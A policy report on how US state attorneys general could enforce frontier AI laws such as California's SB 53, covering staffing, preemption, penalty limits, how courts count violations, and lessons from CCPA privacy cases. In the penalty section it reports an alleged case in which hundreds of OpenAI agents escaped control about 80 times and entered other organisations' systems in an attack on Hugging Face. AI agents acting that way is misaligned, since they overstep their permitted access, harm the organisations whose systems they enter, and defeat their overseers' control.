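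Lawyers can prove many violations of SB 53 from ordinary business records, so the pay gap matters less than it seems. When the records are technical, an ordinary software engineer may be enough, for instance to check access logs for whether outside experts used a model. If an office needs a leading researcher to testify on whether a test was adequate, it could hire one for a few weeks.

Privacy enforcement is a natural place for attorneys general to recruit technologists. Ashkan Soltani, the first executive director of California's privacy agency, was previously chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission. A privacy technologist can visit a website, refuse to be tracked and record whether the site sends the data to advertisers anyway, which gives the state evidence before the company knows about the investigation. This method will rarely show whether a developer has kept the promises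 in its frontier AI framework, but the technologist would also know what records a software company keeps and for how long, which would help lawyers write a precise subpoena.

### What New York City's hiring law shows about expertise

The enforcement of New York City's Local Law 144 provides a rare measurement of how much the quality of a regulator's checks can matter. Since July 2023, the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced the law against employers that use automated tools to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. These employers must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and notify the candidates.

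In December 2025, New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published an audit of that department's work. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. His auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance.

The figures don't show how much of the difference came from technical skill. The auditors found potential violations, none of them proven, and they had a reason to search hard because they were looking for faults in the department's work. They may also have had more time. Still, a few borderline cases cannot explain a gap of 1 to 17.

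The law mainly requires companies to publish a summary and give notice, and anyone can check much of that without examining the hiring tool. The city may therefore have lacked time and training more than knowledge of machine learning. That is fairly encouraging for an attorney general, because teaching a paralegal to recognize a complete transparency report costs far less than hiring an AI researcher. But the city's experience also shows that an office can check every company on its list and still miss most of the violations.

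The Comptroller also found that the department had received only two complaints about the tools. When auditors made test calls to 311, the city's helpline, operators failed to direct three-quarters of them correctly. A regulator that relied on complaints would have concluded that almost everyone was obeying the law. New York's attorney general could avoid this mistake by sending test tips through the portal for AI workers and checking who reads them.

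In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had already sent 155 student investigators to check 391 employers, and found only 18 published bias audits and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, which applies only if a tool replaces or substantially assists a human decision. Each employer judges that for itself, so an outsider cannot tell whether an employer with no published audit uses no such tool, has decided that its tool is not covered, or is ignoring the law.

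When a developer files no incident reports under SB 53, the absence is just as hard to interpret, but California has only a small number of companies to oversee. A team of eight could question each large frontier developer every year about the events the developer decided not to report, which would be impossible with thousands of employers.

### Borrowing and sharing expertise

An office without enough experts on staff can hire them for a particular case. California's estimates for both SB 53 and the gambling team include outside consultants. If an expert charged $500 an hour and spent 1,000 hours reading records, writing a report and testifying, the bill would be $500,000, nearly a quarter of the yearly budget for SB 53.

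Attorneys general may also struggle to find an expert with no connection to the defendant. Many people who understand frontier models have worked for a developer, own shares in one, or need its cooperation for their research. METR, for example, relied on OpenAI for access when it investigated the Hugging Face attack. University researchers may be more independent but know less about how companies work internally. Former employees know the most, but a defense lawyer would suggest they hold a grudge.

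States can also share staff and knowledge. In April 2025, California's privacy agency and seven attorneys general, including California's, announced the Consortium of Privacy Regulators, whose members share expertise and coordinate investigations. A state with a good technologist can help others that lack one. New York and Illinois, the other two states with frontier AI laws, were not founding members, so they would need to join or make a similar arrangement with California. Cooperation would reduce duplicate work, because developers will publish nearly identical documents in all three states and one team could check them. Sharing evidence is harder than sharing advice, because state laws limit what officials may disclose from subpoenaed records. Several states may also need a shared expert's help at the same time.

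In a multistate action, several attorneys general investigate or sue the same company together. Mondaq's *Where AI Regulation Stands Today Part 2* warns companies that such cooperation can bring simultaneous investigations and nationwide obligations. One state may lead on technical evidence while another drafts the legal arguments, so each office spends less than it would alone. But the states must agree on a strategy and a settlement, which takes time and can weaken their demands. A company can also try to settle first with the states that want the least.

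These cases may not bring in much money for enforcement. In November 2026, 42 attorneys general reached a $183.5 million settlement with Acima, a lease-to-own finance company, over deceptive advertising. According to Crowell & Moring's *State AG News* (2026), the states receive $1.5 million, or about $36,000 each if they divide it equally. Most of the value goes to consumers, as restitution or reductions in what they owe. That is the right priority, but an office cannot count on a multistate settlement to pay for hiring another technologist.

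Only three attorneys general can sue under the frontier AI laws, so a larger coalition would have to rely on general consumer protection statutes. From 2027, the three could jointly investigate a false statement about catastrophic risk, and each could seek penalties under their own state's act.

Another option is to hire contingency counsel, private lawyers who are paid a share of what the state recovers, as Texas has done in large privacy cases. The state gets experienced lawyers without paying them in advance, and the firm bears the loss if the case fails. But a lawyer paid this way has a personal financial interest in the outcome of a public case. In *County of Santa Clara v. Superior Court* (2010), the California Supreme Court let local governments use contingency counsel in a lawsuit over lead paint, provided that government lawyers kept full control of the case. The government lawyers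 had to decide whether to settle, and the defendants had to be able to contact them directly.

Contingency counsel would fit SB 53 poorly. The act limits penalties to $1 million per violation, so a firm with a 25% share would earn at most $250,000 from proving one, possibly after years of work. A large consumer protection case would be more attractive. But the most useful result in an AI case may be a court order to monitor agents or run better tests, and the firm would earn nothing from that order. It would therefore have a reason to trade a strict injunction for a larger payment. The attorney general could pay a fixed fee instead, but the money would have to come from the state's budget.

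Some states have turned to AI companies for help. In November 2025, the attorneys general of North Carolina and Utah announced a task force with AI developers, including OpenAI and Microsoft, to create safeguards for consumers. The Attorney General Alliance, an association of attorneys general, is also involved. Troutman Pepper Locke, a law firm that represents companies in state investigations, describes plans for a "standing forum" and a particular focus on children's safety.

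A task force like this is more useful for designing safeguards than for finding violations. An office can learn a lot from it at almost no cost, such as what safety filters can do and which changes are technically easy, but the companies decide what to explain. An official who meets a company's engineers every month may also become reluctant to sue it, and engineers who expect a lawsuit will be careful about what they say.

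### Defending the laws in court

An attorney general may have to defend a transparency law before having a chance to enforce it. On 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect, xAI sued to stop it. The company made three constitutional arguments, according to Mondaq, a site that publishes law-firm articles:

- the law takes xAI's property without compensation, because it forces the company to reveal valuable secrets about its training data;
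- it compels the company to speak, in violation of the First Amendment;
- it is too vague for a company to know what it must disclose.

California can answer the first argument by noting that the act requires only a "high-level summary", which a company could write without revealing its methods. That answer makes the third argument harder to rebut, since the act does not specify how much detail a high-level summary needs. The state would have to argue that the twelve required items make the duty clear enough while leaving companies room to protect their secrets.

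The argument about compelled speech may be the most important for other transparency laws. Courts generally accept laws that make companies disclose plain facts about their products, but they examine a law more strictly if it makes a company express opinions on controversial subjects. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that California was probably compelling such opinions when it required social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. The state later settled and agreed to pay about $345,000 of X's legal fees. A list of datasets looks much more like plain fact. A framework under SB 53 is less clear, because a developer has to describe how it judges catastrophic risk and could argue that this is an opinion on a disputed subject. The state could reply that the act lets each company describe its own approach and doesn't require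 it to adopt a particular view.

If a court blocked AB 2013, the attorney general could not enforce it, and other developers would probably reuse xAI's arguments to challenge SB 53. These consequences could matter much more than the legal fees, so the state has to assign experienced lawyers to the case, even though winning would only leave AB 2013 in force.

### The federal order and preemption

The federal government is another possible opponent. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, arguing that differing state rules hold back American companies. According to AI Agent Store's *Ethics & Safety Weekly AI News* (2026), a newsletter from a directory of AI products, the order requires the US Attorney General to create a task force to challenge state AI laws that the administration considers unconstitutional or preempted (displaced by federal law).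 It also gave the Department of Commerce 90 days to evaluate state laws and identify targets, and requires the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard that would override conflicting state rules.

The order cannot repeal a state law, so SB 53 remains in force unless a court blocks it or Congress overrides it. To win in court, the task force would have to show that the law conflicts with a federal statute or the Constitution. The Federal Communications Commission would also face a dispute over whether Congress gave it authority over AI developers. But the states would have to pay for this litigation even if they won every case.

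The order seeks to avoid preempting state laws on some subjects, including children's safety online. Cases about chatbots and children should therefore be safer from the task force than cases under SB 53 or AB 2013, which gives attorneys general another reason to prefer them. New York Governor Kathy Hochul still signed the RAISE Act later the same month. Government Technology's *New York’s New AI Law Creates Oversight Office, Standards* described the period as a "challenging time" for state AI policy.

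Congress could preempt the state laws much more securely than the president can. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act as a discussion draft, an early step used to collect comments. Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that the draft would put requirements on the largest frontier developers. After the November elections, Crowell & Moring wrote that the incoming majorities in Congress had promised federal legislation on AI, while Legal 500 considered new federal laws uncertain.

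The effect on attorneys general would depend on the wording of any federal law. Congress could end the states' power to enforce their own frontier AI laws but leave their consumer protection statutes alone, in which case a lawsuit like California's against OpenAI could continue. It could also let attorneys general enforce the federal rules, as it has done in some other areas. Until Congress decides, an office that hires specialists in the RAISE Act or SB 53 risks losing most of the work it hired them for. It would be sensible to hire people who can also work on privacy, cybersecurity and fraud, which New York's plan for the ASSET Unit seems to allow.

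### Other demands on the same offices

AI is a small part of an attorney general's work. The table shows some of the new work for which California's Department of Justice requested money in 2026–27. The figures come from the Senate committee, except those for antitrust, which Eichelberger (2026) reported for the news service MLex.

| New work | Positions | Amount requested for 2026–27 |
|---|---|---|
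| Legal disputes with the federal government | Not listed | $10 million, on top of earlier funding |
| Antitrust investigations and lawsuits | 16, temporary | $4.1 million |
| SB 53 | 8 | $2.2 million |
| AB 853, on disclosing AI-generated content | 4 | $1.2 million |
| Illegal online gambling | 3 | $1.1 million |
| Warning labels on social media | 2 | $595,000 |

Disputes with the federal government cost the most by far. The department spent $20.4 million on them in 2024–25 and projected $34 million for 2025–26, about 15 times its yearly request for SB 53. By March 2026, it had filed more than 50 lawsuits against the current administration over issues such as federal funding, health care and immigration. This work has its own budget, so it doesn't directly take money from AI enforcement. But part of it is done by the Public Rights Division, which also handles consumer protection, and the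 division's most experienced trial lawyers cannot work on two large cases at once.

Federal policy also adds work when federal agencies do less and states try to fill the gap. California requested the 16 antitrust positions in response to reduced federal enforcement, and it expected to need 34 a year later. If federal agencies also did less consumer protection, the extra work would fall directly on the unit that enforces SB 53.

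Elections also affect what an office can do. Legal 500 reports that thirteen new attorneys general will take office in January 2027, and that some campaigned on issues such as AI safety and algorithmic pricing. This could increase support for multistate investigations of AI companies. But elected officials get much more credit for suing a famous company, which voters can see, than for checking whether a transparency report is complete.

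A change of leadership can interrupt cases as well. A new attorney general may appoint different senior staff, drop a predecessor's priorities or leave a coalition. If an AI case takes about three years, as California expects its gambling cases to, a case that starts in the middle of a four-year term will outlast the term. Career lawyers and technologists usually stay when the attorney general changes and can explain to the successor what the evidence shows and why the case is worth finishing.

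## How large the penalties are beside the companies

If California proves that a large frontier developer broke SB 53, a court can fine the company at most $1 million for each violation. That is less than half of the governor's one-year budget request for the attorney general's SB 53 team. A company with $40 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million in about 13 minutes. The total could be large if a court counted many violations, but SB 53 doesn't define what counts as a single violation.

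### The limits in each law

The table shows how long the same company, with revenue of $40 billion a year, would take to bring in the amount of each penalty limit. It includes the European Union's AI Act, which also regulates the developers of large general-purpose models.

| Law | Limit for a first violation | Limit for a later violation | Time to earn the higher amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million | $1 million | 13 minutes |
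| New York RAISE Act, as amended | $1 million | $3 million | 39 minutes |
| Illinois SB 315 | $1 million | $3 million | 39 minutes |
| California Unfair Competition Law (UCL) | $2,500 | $2,500 | 2 seconds |
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | 3% of yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The same | 11 days |

These are all maximums, and the three state AI safety laws tie the actual amount to the severity of the violation.

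Legislators cut California's maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million in 2025 to address opponents' concerns, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. They also raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million. The smallest company covered could have been fined 10% of its yearly revenue for one violation under the earlier version, compared with 0.2% under the final act. A court could have avoided such a harsh fine for one bad document by setting a lower amount, so the cut matters most for the largest companies and the worst violations, where a court might have wanted to use the full $10 million.

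New York made a similar cut after the governor signed the law. The original penalty section, which still circulates as New York Legislature's *N.Y. General Business § 1422* (2026), allowed up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. It also let the attorney general seek an injunction or a declaration that the company had broken the law. The current text, New York Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*, has the lower limits and mentions neither remedy. The attorney general may still be able to use Executive Law section 63(12) to get an injunction against repeated violations.

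Some legal guides still give the old amounts. For example, an alert by the law firm Alston & Bird gives maximum penalties of $10 million and $30 million, based on the text signed in December 2025, before the amendments. Readers can quickly spot an outdated guide by its section numbers, because the amended act puts the penalties in section 1427 and uses section 1422 for incident reports.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538* adopts New York's amended limits but adds a violation, letting the attorney general seek a penalty from a large developer that fails to get its yearly third-party audit. The money goes into a state fund for the attorney general's court-ordered and voluntary compliance payments. The act also preserves all remedies under existing law, so the office could bring a consumer fraud claim over the same conduct.

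With a penalty of $1,000 a day, a developer that refused to register in New York or Illinois for a year would owe that state $365,000, plus any unpaid fees. The daily penalties would take more than two and a half years to reach $1 million.

Neither New York nor Illinois defines a "first" or a "subsequent" violation. Suppose a company breaks three promises in its framework and the attorney general sues over all three at once. The maximum penalty is $7 million if the second and third breaches count as subsequent violations, but $3 million if a violation is subsequent only when a court has already penalized the company. Under the second reading, the higher limit for subsequent violations would rarely apply, because a company would have to lose one case and then break the law again.

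### Valuation, revenue and cash

Press reports often compare fines with a company's valuation. Reuters (2026) reports in *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation, Bloomberg News reports* that OpenAI was valued at $852 billion in March 2026. A $1 million penalty is about 0.00012% of that, or about 0.00007% of the $1.4 trillion valuation OpenAI was reportedly seeking in September. The March figure is more reliable because it came from a funding round, while the later one was an asking price.

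A valuation is an estimate of what the whole company is worth, based on the price investors paid for a small part of it. It mostly reflects profits they hope the company will make years from now. OpenAI could not sell all its shares at that price, and it cannot pay a fine with its valuation. Comparing a penalty with the valuation is most useful for judging whether shareholders would notice the penalty. They would not notice a $1 million fine, but they might notice a court order that delayed the next model.

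Revenue, the money customers pay a company over a period, is a better measure for comparing the burden on companies of different sizes, and SB 53 uses it to decide which developers are large. The Business Times (2026) reported in August that OpenAI's revenue had passed a rate of $40 billion a year (*ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*). In late September, Axios (2026) put the rate near $70 billion (*OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*). At that rate, the company would take in $1 million in seven and a half minutes, compared with 13 minutes at the August rate.

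Both figures should be read with caution. Companies usually calculate such a rate by assuming that recent sales will continue for a year, so it can be far higher than what a fast-growing company earned over the previous twelve months. Axios also relied on unnamed sources. But the conclusion holds for either figure, since even a company with annual revenue of $4 billion would take in enough to cover the maximum penalty in a little over two hours. A company at SB 53's threshold of $500 million would need about 17.5 hours.

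Cash is a better measure than revenue of whether a company can pay a penalty. A developer can have billions in revenue and still lose money because it spends even more on chips, electricity and staff. It then depends on investors to pay its bills, including any fines. A large penalty could therefore hurt a developer with a high valuation if it could not raise more money.

According to the Los Angeles Times, an August report found that California had attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. One maximum penalty under SB 53 is about 0.0005% of that half. This comparison is rough because "linked to" may cover more than the money the companies themselves received. The investment also helped move the state's projected budget from a deficit to a surplus, which gives California a financial reason not to seek a penalty that would seriously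 damage either company.

None of these measures shows what a company gained by breaking the law. Whether a penalty deters depends on how it compares with that gain and on the chance of being caught.

### The European comparison

Article 101 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model up to 3% of the revenue its whole business earned worldwide in the previous financial year, or €15 million if that is higher. The two limits are equal at revenue of €500 million, so the percentage sets the maximum for nearly every company that SB 53 treats as large.

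For a developer with $500 million in revenue, the European maximum penalty is at least 15 times the $1 million maximum for one violation of California's SB 53. For a developer with $40 billion in revenue, the European maximum is $1.2 billion, or 1,200 times California's. The European maximum doubles if the company's revenue doubles, but California's stays at $1 million until the legislature changes it.

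The gap is somewhat smaller for companies that grow quickly. A developer that had revenue of $10 billion last year and is now earning at a rate of $40 billion a year has a European limit of $300 million, because the limit is based on last year's revenue. The Commission must also consider how serious the violation was and how long it lasted, and keep the fine proportionate. It has to find that the company acted intentionally or negligently, whereas under SB 53 a company can be liable for breaking its framework by honest mistake.

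Basing the maximum fine on a percentage of total revenue can also produce odd results. A company that earned $400 billion, mostly from advertising, would face a maximum of $12 billion over a model that brought in very little. An independent developer with an identical model might face a maximum a hundred times lower. Defenders of percentage fines can answer that the richer company would barely notice a smaller fine, and that the Commission can choose an amount below the maximum.

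Under the European law, the Commission can also impose the same level of fine on a company that gives incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request, or refuses access to a model for an evaluation. California's attorney general, who accuses OpenAI of withholding records, cannot fine a company for a slow or incomplete response to a subpoena.

### How courts count violations under the UCL

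California has used the UCL to win one of the largest penalties in the state's history, even though the statute's limit is $2,500 per violation. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a state appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against the company and its subsidiary Ethicon, which sold surgical mesh for pelvic conditions. The trial court had found that Ethicon misled doctors and patients for 17 years about the risks of the mesh, which left some patients with severe and permanent pain.

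The trial court counted every misleading set of instructions and every misleading marketing communication as a separate violation. It found 153,351 violations of the UCL and 121,844 of the False Advertising Law, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Opposes Review of $302 Million J&J Pelvic Mesh Fine*. Both laws have a $2,500 limit per violation, and a single brochure could violate both. The judge set the penalty at $1,250 per violation, half of what the attorney general had requested. The total for all 275,195 violations was almost $344 million.

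Ethicon wanted the court to count days instead. At $1,250 a day, even all 17 years would have come to about $7.8 million under each statute. The method of counting therefore affected the total far more than whether the judge chose $1,250 or the full $2,500.

Neither statute defines a single violation, so courts decide case by case. The appeals court relied on three earlier decisions:

- In *People v. Superior Court (Olson)* (1979), a real estate agent had placed misleading newspaper advertisements. The state wanted to count every copy of the paper, but for the *Los Angeles Times* alone that could have meant a penalty above $2.5 billion under each statute. The court held that this would violate due process, the constitutional right to fair treatment by the state. It counted at least one violation for each publication, plus one for each person who read the advertisement or responded to it.
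- In *People v. Morse* (1993), a lawyer had mailed misleading offers to homeowners. The court counted every letter, because he had chosen the recipients and designed the letters to get their attention. The state did not have to prove that each homeowner read one.
- In *People v. JTH Tax* (2013), a company that prepared tax returns had run misleading advertisements on television and in newspapers. The court accepted a count based on a percentage of the total audience, using television ratings. It warned against making proof so difficult that penalties became useless.

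The common idea is that the number of violations should be reasonably related to what the company gained, or could have gained, from the deception. Because Ethicon had aimed its material at doctors who might use the mesh and patients who might need it, the appeals court thought it reasonable to count each item as a violation, as in the case of the mailed letters.

The state's accountant estimated the number of brochures from orders placed by sales staff, without subtracting any that were never handed out. The appeals court would have preferred a correction, but it accepted the estimate because Ethicon admitted that it could not say how many brochures it had distributed and never proposed a better method. A company with poor records may therefore have to accept the state's estimate.

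The trial court also penalized Ethicon for thousands of conversations at sales visits, meals and health fairs, reasoning that the company trained its staff to give the same message. The National Association of Attorneys General's *February Consumer Protection Article of the Month* notes that Ethicon objected to this on appeal. The appeals court agreed that the state had not shown what anyone said in those conversations, and it removed about $42 million in penalties. An attorney general who wanted to penalize an AI company for assurances its sales staff gave to business customers would need recordings, notes or witnesses to show what the staff said.

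Judges must also consider how serious, persistent and willful the misconduct was, and they may look at the defendant's assets, debts and net worth. Johnson & Johnson's final penalty was about 0.43% of its net worth, which was more than $70.4 billion. The same share of OpenAI's March valuation would be about $3.7 billion. That figure shows the scale but does not predict a penalty, because the valuation is based on future growth rather than on assets minus debts.

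### What the count could mean for OpenAI

California's lawsuit against OpenAI seeks the UCL penalty from each defendant separately. IBTimes UK notes that the complaint leaves room to add up to 100 defendants to the two it names. The maximum for the two named defendants varies enormously with the unit:

| What the court counts | Number | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Days of the attack on Hugging Face, rounded up | 3 | $15,000 |
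| Times OpenAI lost control of its agents | 80 | $400,000 |
| Agents that took part in the attack | 700 | $3.5 million |
| Californians who read a misleading safety statement | 1 million (invented) | $5 billion |

The second row is 80 incidents times two defendants times $2,500. The state alleges more than 80 incidents, so the true maximum would be slightly higher. Each row assumes both defendants are liable for every violation, which OpenAI could dispute.

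The first three units fit the claim that OpenAI acted unfairly or unlawfully by letting its agents enter other organizations' systems. A court might also count each system the agents entered, since one agent could break into several. But for the claim that OpenAI deceived the public about its safety practices, the earlier cases suggest counting misleading statements and the people they reached.

OpenAI would probably compare its safety pages to the newspaper advertisements in *Olson*, because it published them for anyone to read. The state could then seek a penalty for each publication and for each person it could prove had read it. Readership may be easier to prove for a website than for a newspaper, because server logs record visits. But the logs would not show who read the misleading passage, or whether a visitor was a potential customer, a journalist or an automated program. OpenAI gains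 little from a journalist's visit, so a judge might refuse to count it.

Documents that OpenAI sent to business customers would be closer to Ethicon's instructions for doctors. A bank deciding whether to give an AI agent access to its systems has a reason to read a safety report, and OpenAI has a commercial reason to reassure the bank. If the state could show that 10,000 such customers received a misleading report, the maximum penalty would be $25 million for each defendant. Counting these customers seems a more realistic basis for a large penalty than counting everyone who uses ChatGPT, since most users have probably never read about how OpenAI tests its models.

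A judge who accepted a high count could still choose a small amount for each violation. At $10 each, a million violations would cost a defendant $10 million. The constitutional ban on excessive fines also limits penalties. California courts consider how blameworthy the defendant was, how the penalty relates to the harm, what similar statutes allow, and whether the defendant can pay.

OpenAI could argue that a UCL penalty in the billions was excessive because, in SB 53, the legislature dealt specifically with false statements about catastrophic risk and limited the penalty to $1 million. Ethicon could point to a similar limit, since federal law capped certain penalties over medical devices at $1 million. The appeals court accepted that this might favor Ethicon, but it gave more weight to the company's severe misconduct, the harm to patients and Johnson & Johnson's wealth. California would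 find it harder to show harm, since nobody has reported an injury from the attack on Hugging Face.

The state is also claiming OpenAI's profits from the alleged misconduct. That claim has no fixed limit, so in theory it could be worth more than the penalties. But the state would have to show which profits came from unsafe testing, and internal tests have no customers. The state could argue that OpenAI saved money on safeguards or released products sooner, but either amount would be hard to calculate.

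### What the unit is under SB 53

Public.Law's copy of section 22757.15 sets the limit "per violation" and does not define the term. No court has ruled on what counts as one violation, and the attorney general has no power to settle the question by regulation. The section's wording is fairly clear on this for some violations but offers almost no guidance for others.

A developer violates the act if it "fails to publish or transmit a compliant document", so violations of this kind should be counted by document. Three models released without transparency reports should count as three violations, with a maximum penalty of $3 million. A single report that omits five required items is probably one violation, because the company failed to publish one compliant document. The state could still use the number of omissions to argue for a higher penalty.

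For incidents, the wording just as clearly supports counting each one that the company failed to report as a separate violation. If all 80 of OpenAI's losses of control had been reportable, which is unlikely, the maximum penalty under SB 53 would have been $80 million, compared with $400,000 for two defendants under the UCL.

False statements are harder to count. The act penalizes a developer that "makes a statement", which suggests one violation each time the developer makes one. If a developer puts a false claim about outside testing in a transparency report, and its chief executive repeats it in an interview and a social media post, the state could plausibly count three violations. The company would argue that it made one false claim, and a judge might agree if the post only linked to the report.

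Counting each reader as a separate violation, as courts sometimes do under the UCL, would make little sense under SB 53. The limit is $1 million per violation, so a statement that reached 1,000 people would carry a maximum penalty of $1 billion. A court would probably see the same due process problem as in *Olson*. SB 53 also refers to making a statement, not to the size of its audience.

The number of violations is most uncertain when a company breaks its own framework. If the framework promises outside testing for every model, a company that skips it for three models has arguably committed three violations. But if the company promises continuous monitoring of its agents and the monitoring fails for 60 days, a court could count one violation, worth at most $1 million, or one for each day, worth up to $60 million. It could also count one for each unmonitored agent, which might mean thousands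 of violations.

Legislators usually say so when they want a daily penalty, which is an argument against counting days. New York and Illinois set daily penalties for unfiled disclosure statements but not for the violations that their attorneys general can take to court. SB 53's penalty section has no daily rate either. Courts also sometimes read penalty provisions narrowly, on the principle that people should know in advance what they risk.

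The state could reply that SB 53 requires courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes. If the penalty for 60 days without monitoring were no larger than the penalty for one day, a company that discovered the failure would have less reason to fix it quickly. A court could partly address this concern by treating a long breach as more severe, but it could not impose more than $1 million for a single violation.

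The way a company writes its framework could also affect the number of violations. If violations are counted by promise, a developer that makes 20 separate, precise promises gives the state 20 possible violations, while one that promises "appropriate safeguards" may give it only one. This would put the more careful developer at a further disadvantage, because precise promises are already easier to enforce. Counting by model or by event would avoid some of that disadvantage.

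California's legislature could define in one sentence what counts as a single violation. New York's new office has broad power to make rules under the RAISE Act and might use it to clarify what counts there, although a court would still decide the penalty. Otherwise, a judge will have to decide the question. That could take years, because companies often settle, and a settlement usually gives a total sum but not the number of violations it covers.

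## What California's privacy enforcement shows

California's attorney general has enforced the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) since July 2020. Like the AI laws, the CCPA makes companies publish statements about their own conduct, so its enforcement record shows how the same office might handle SB 53. A covered business must tell people what personal information it collects and whether it sells that information. It must also let them opt out of the sale or "sharing" of their data, which in the act means passing it to other companies for targeted advertising. A company can owe up to $2,500 per violation, or $7,500 if the violation was intentional or involved a child under 16. Both limits rise with inflation.

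California has two enforcers for the CCPA (National Law Review, *Escalated CCPA Enforcement Delivers Record $2.75M Settlement and Expanded Focus*, 2026). The attorney general sues companies, and the California Privacy Protection Agency (CalPrivacy) can fine them by decision of its own board. Voters created the agency in 2020, and it gained the power to enforce the law in July 2023.

### The main cases

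Almost all the companies in this table settled, so the conduct listed is what the enforcer alleged, not what a court found. The last column uses the worldwide revenue of the whole company or its parent in a recent year.

| Company, enforcer and date | Alleged conduct | Amount | Inquiry to outcome | Share of yearly revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sephora (attorney general, August 2022) | Sold customers' data without saying so and ignored opt-out signals | $1.2 million | 14 months from notice | Not published separately |
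| DoorDash (attorney general, February 2024) | Sold customers' data without notice or a chance to opt out | $375,000 | Unclear | 0.004% |
| Honda (CalPrivacy, March 2025) | Made people verify their identity before opting out | $632,500 | Began in 2023 | 0.0004% |
| Healthline (attorney general, July 2025) | Sent advertisers the titles of health articles after readers had opted out | $1.55 million | Unclear | Private company |
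| Tractor Supply (CalPrivacy, September 2025) | Had an outdated privacy policy and lacked contracts with advertising companies | $1.35 million | Unclear | 0.009% |
| Disney (attorney general, February 2026) | Applied an opt-out to one device or service instead of the whole account | $2.75 million | 25 months | 0.003% |
| PlayOn Sports (CalPrivacy, March 2026) | Gave ticket buyers no working way to opt out of tracking | $1.1 million | Began in 2024 | Private company |
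| Ford (CalPrivacy, March 2026) | Made people verify their identity before opting out | $375,703 | Began in 2023 | 0.0002% |
| General Motors (attorney general and four district attorneys, May 2026) | Secretly sold drivers' location and driving data | $12.75 million | Began in 2023 | 0.007% |
| Lyft (attorney general, October 2026) | Had no way to opt out inside its app | $1.8 million | 19 months | 0.03% |
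| FedEx (CalPrivacy, November 2026) | Denied selling or sharing data while trackers on its website did so | $2.975 million | Unclear | 0.003% |
| Hertz (CalPrivacy, November 2026) | Ignored some opt-out signals and used a misleading cookie menu | $1.55 million | Unclear | 0.02% |

The General Motors penalty is the largest under the CCPA, according to the California Attorney General's *When It Comes to Data Privacy* (2026). The previous record was Disney's, announced in the office's *California Won't Let It Go*. The office's most recent case is against Lyft, described in *Privacy Rights Can’t Be Left in the Rearview* (2026). Among the companies with a percentage in the table, Lyft paid the largest share of its revenue, 0.03%.

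A company's size has had little visible effect on what it pays. CalPrivacy's *Youth Sports Media Company to Pay $1.10 Million Fine, Change Practices* (2026) came out the same week as the Ford decision, and PlayOn paid nearly three times as much as Ford, a company many times its size. Mondaq's *Takeaways From CalPrivacy's $375K Settlement With Ford* suggests that regulators treat awkward opt-out procedures as minor and correctable, but punish companies more heavily when sensitive data or vulnerable people are involved. PlayOn sells tickets to high school events, so many of its users are teenagers.

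The payments are also well below what the law allows. Benesch's *California Keeps Its Foot On The Gas* (2026) reports that CalPrivacy found Polaris, the off-road vehicle maker, committed at least five violations each time an opted-out consumer visited its website. At $2,500 per violation, the maximum penalty for 73 such visits would exceed the $910,986 that Polaris agreed to pay California. The state rarely gets the maximum in a settlement, and settlements under SB 53 are also unlikely to reach that law's $1 million limit.

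### How the state caught Sephora

When someone visits a shop's website, their browser also contacts other companies, such as advertisers, whose tracking code the shop has put on the page. Anyone can record this traffic with ordinary software. The Global Privacy Control is a browser setting that sends websites a request not to sell the user's data. California requires sites that sell data to comply with it.

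The attorney general's office checked more than 100 online retailers, according to Hunton's *First CCPA Enforcement Action Settlement Announced by California AG*. In the state's description of the test, quoted by JD Supra, staff used "commercially available browser extensions" to see which advertising and analytics companies received data from a page. They then turned on the opt-out signal and looked for a change in the traffic, and at Sephora they found none.

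The test showed that data was leaving the visitor's browser, but the state also had to show that Sephora was selling it. The CCPA counts an exchange for anything valuable as a sale, and the California Attorney General's *Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction* likewise defines a sale through trackers to include "other valuable consideration" as well as money. The attorney general alleged that Sephora received free or discounted analytics and advertising in return for its customers' data, so even in this unusually visible case, the state needed to understand Sephora's business arrangements.

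The office notified Sephora on 25 June 2021 and gave it 30 days to fix the problem. Sephora did not, and in August 2022 it agreed to pay $1.2 million. It also had to tell customers that it sold their data, obey the opt-out signal and report to the attorney general on its compliance.

The CCPA let the attorney general issue regulations, and the office used that power to write the rule about the signal. The rule turned a general duty to respect opt-outs into something staff could check with a browser. JD Supra mentions a strong argument that the act did not authorize this rule, though nobody had challenged it in court by then. SB 53 gives the office no comparable power, so it cannot, for instance, require every developer to publish the date of each outside test and the name of the tester, which would make false claims much easier to catch. New York's new office in the Department of Financial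 Services could try to write such a rule under the RAISE Act.

### Sweeps

The check of online retailers was a sweep, in which an office tests or questions many companies about the same possible violation. Once staff have worked out a test, they can repeat it on other companies with little extra work. The office can also sue the worst offenders and warn the rest.

Several of the later cases began with sweeps. The attorney general's January 2024 sweep of streaming services led to settlements with Sling TV and Disney. Hunton's *California AG Announces $1.8 Million Settlement with Lyft for CCPA Violations* reports that the Lyft case came from a March 2025 sweep on location data. CalPrivacy's 2023 review of carmakers led to the Honda and Ford cases, according to Mondaq's *California Continues To Actively Enforce Privacy Opt-Out Rights*. The sweeps were an efficient way to find violations, but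 the cases could still be slow to resolve. Disney settled after two years and Ford after more than two.

Enforcers usually announce the subject of a sweep, so companies that never receive a letter may still check their own websites. But a sweep finds only the fault the office has decided to look for.

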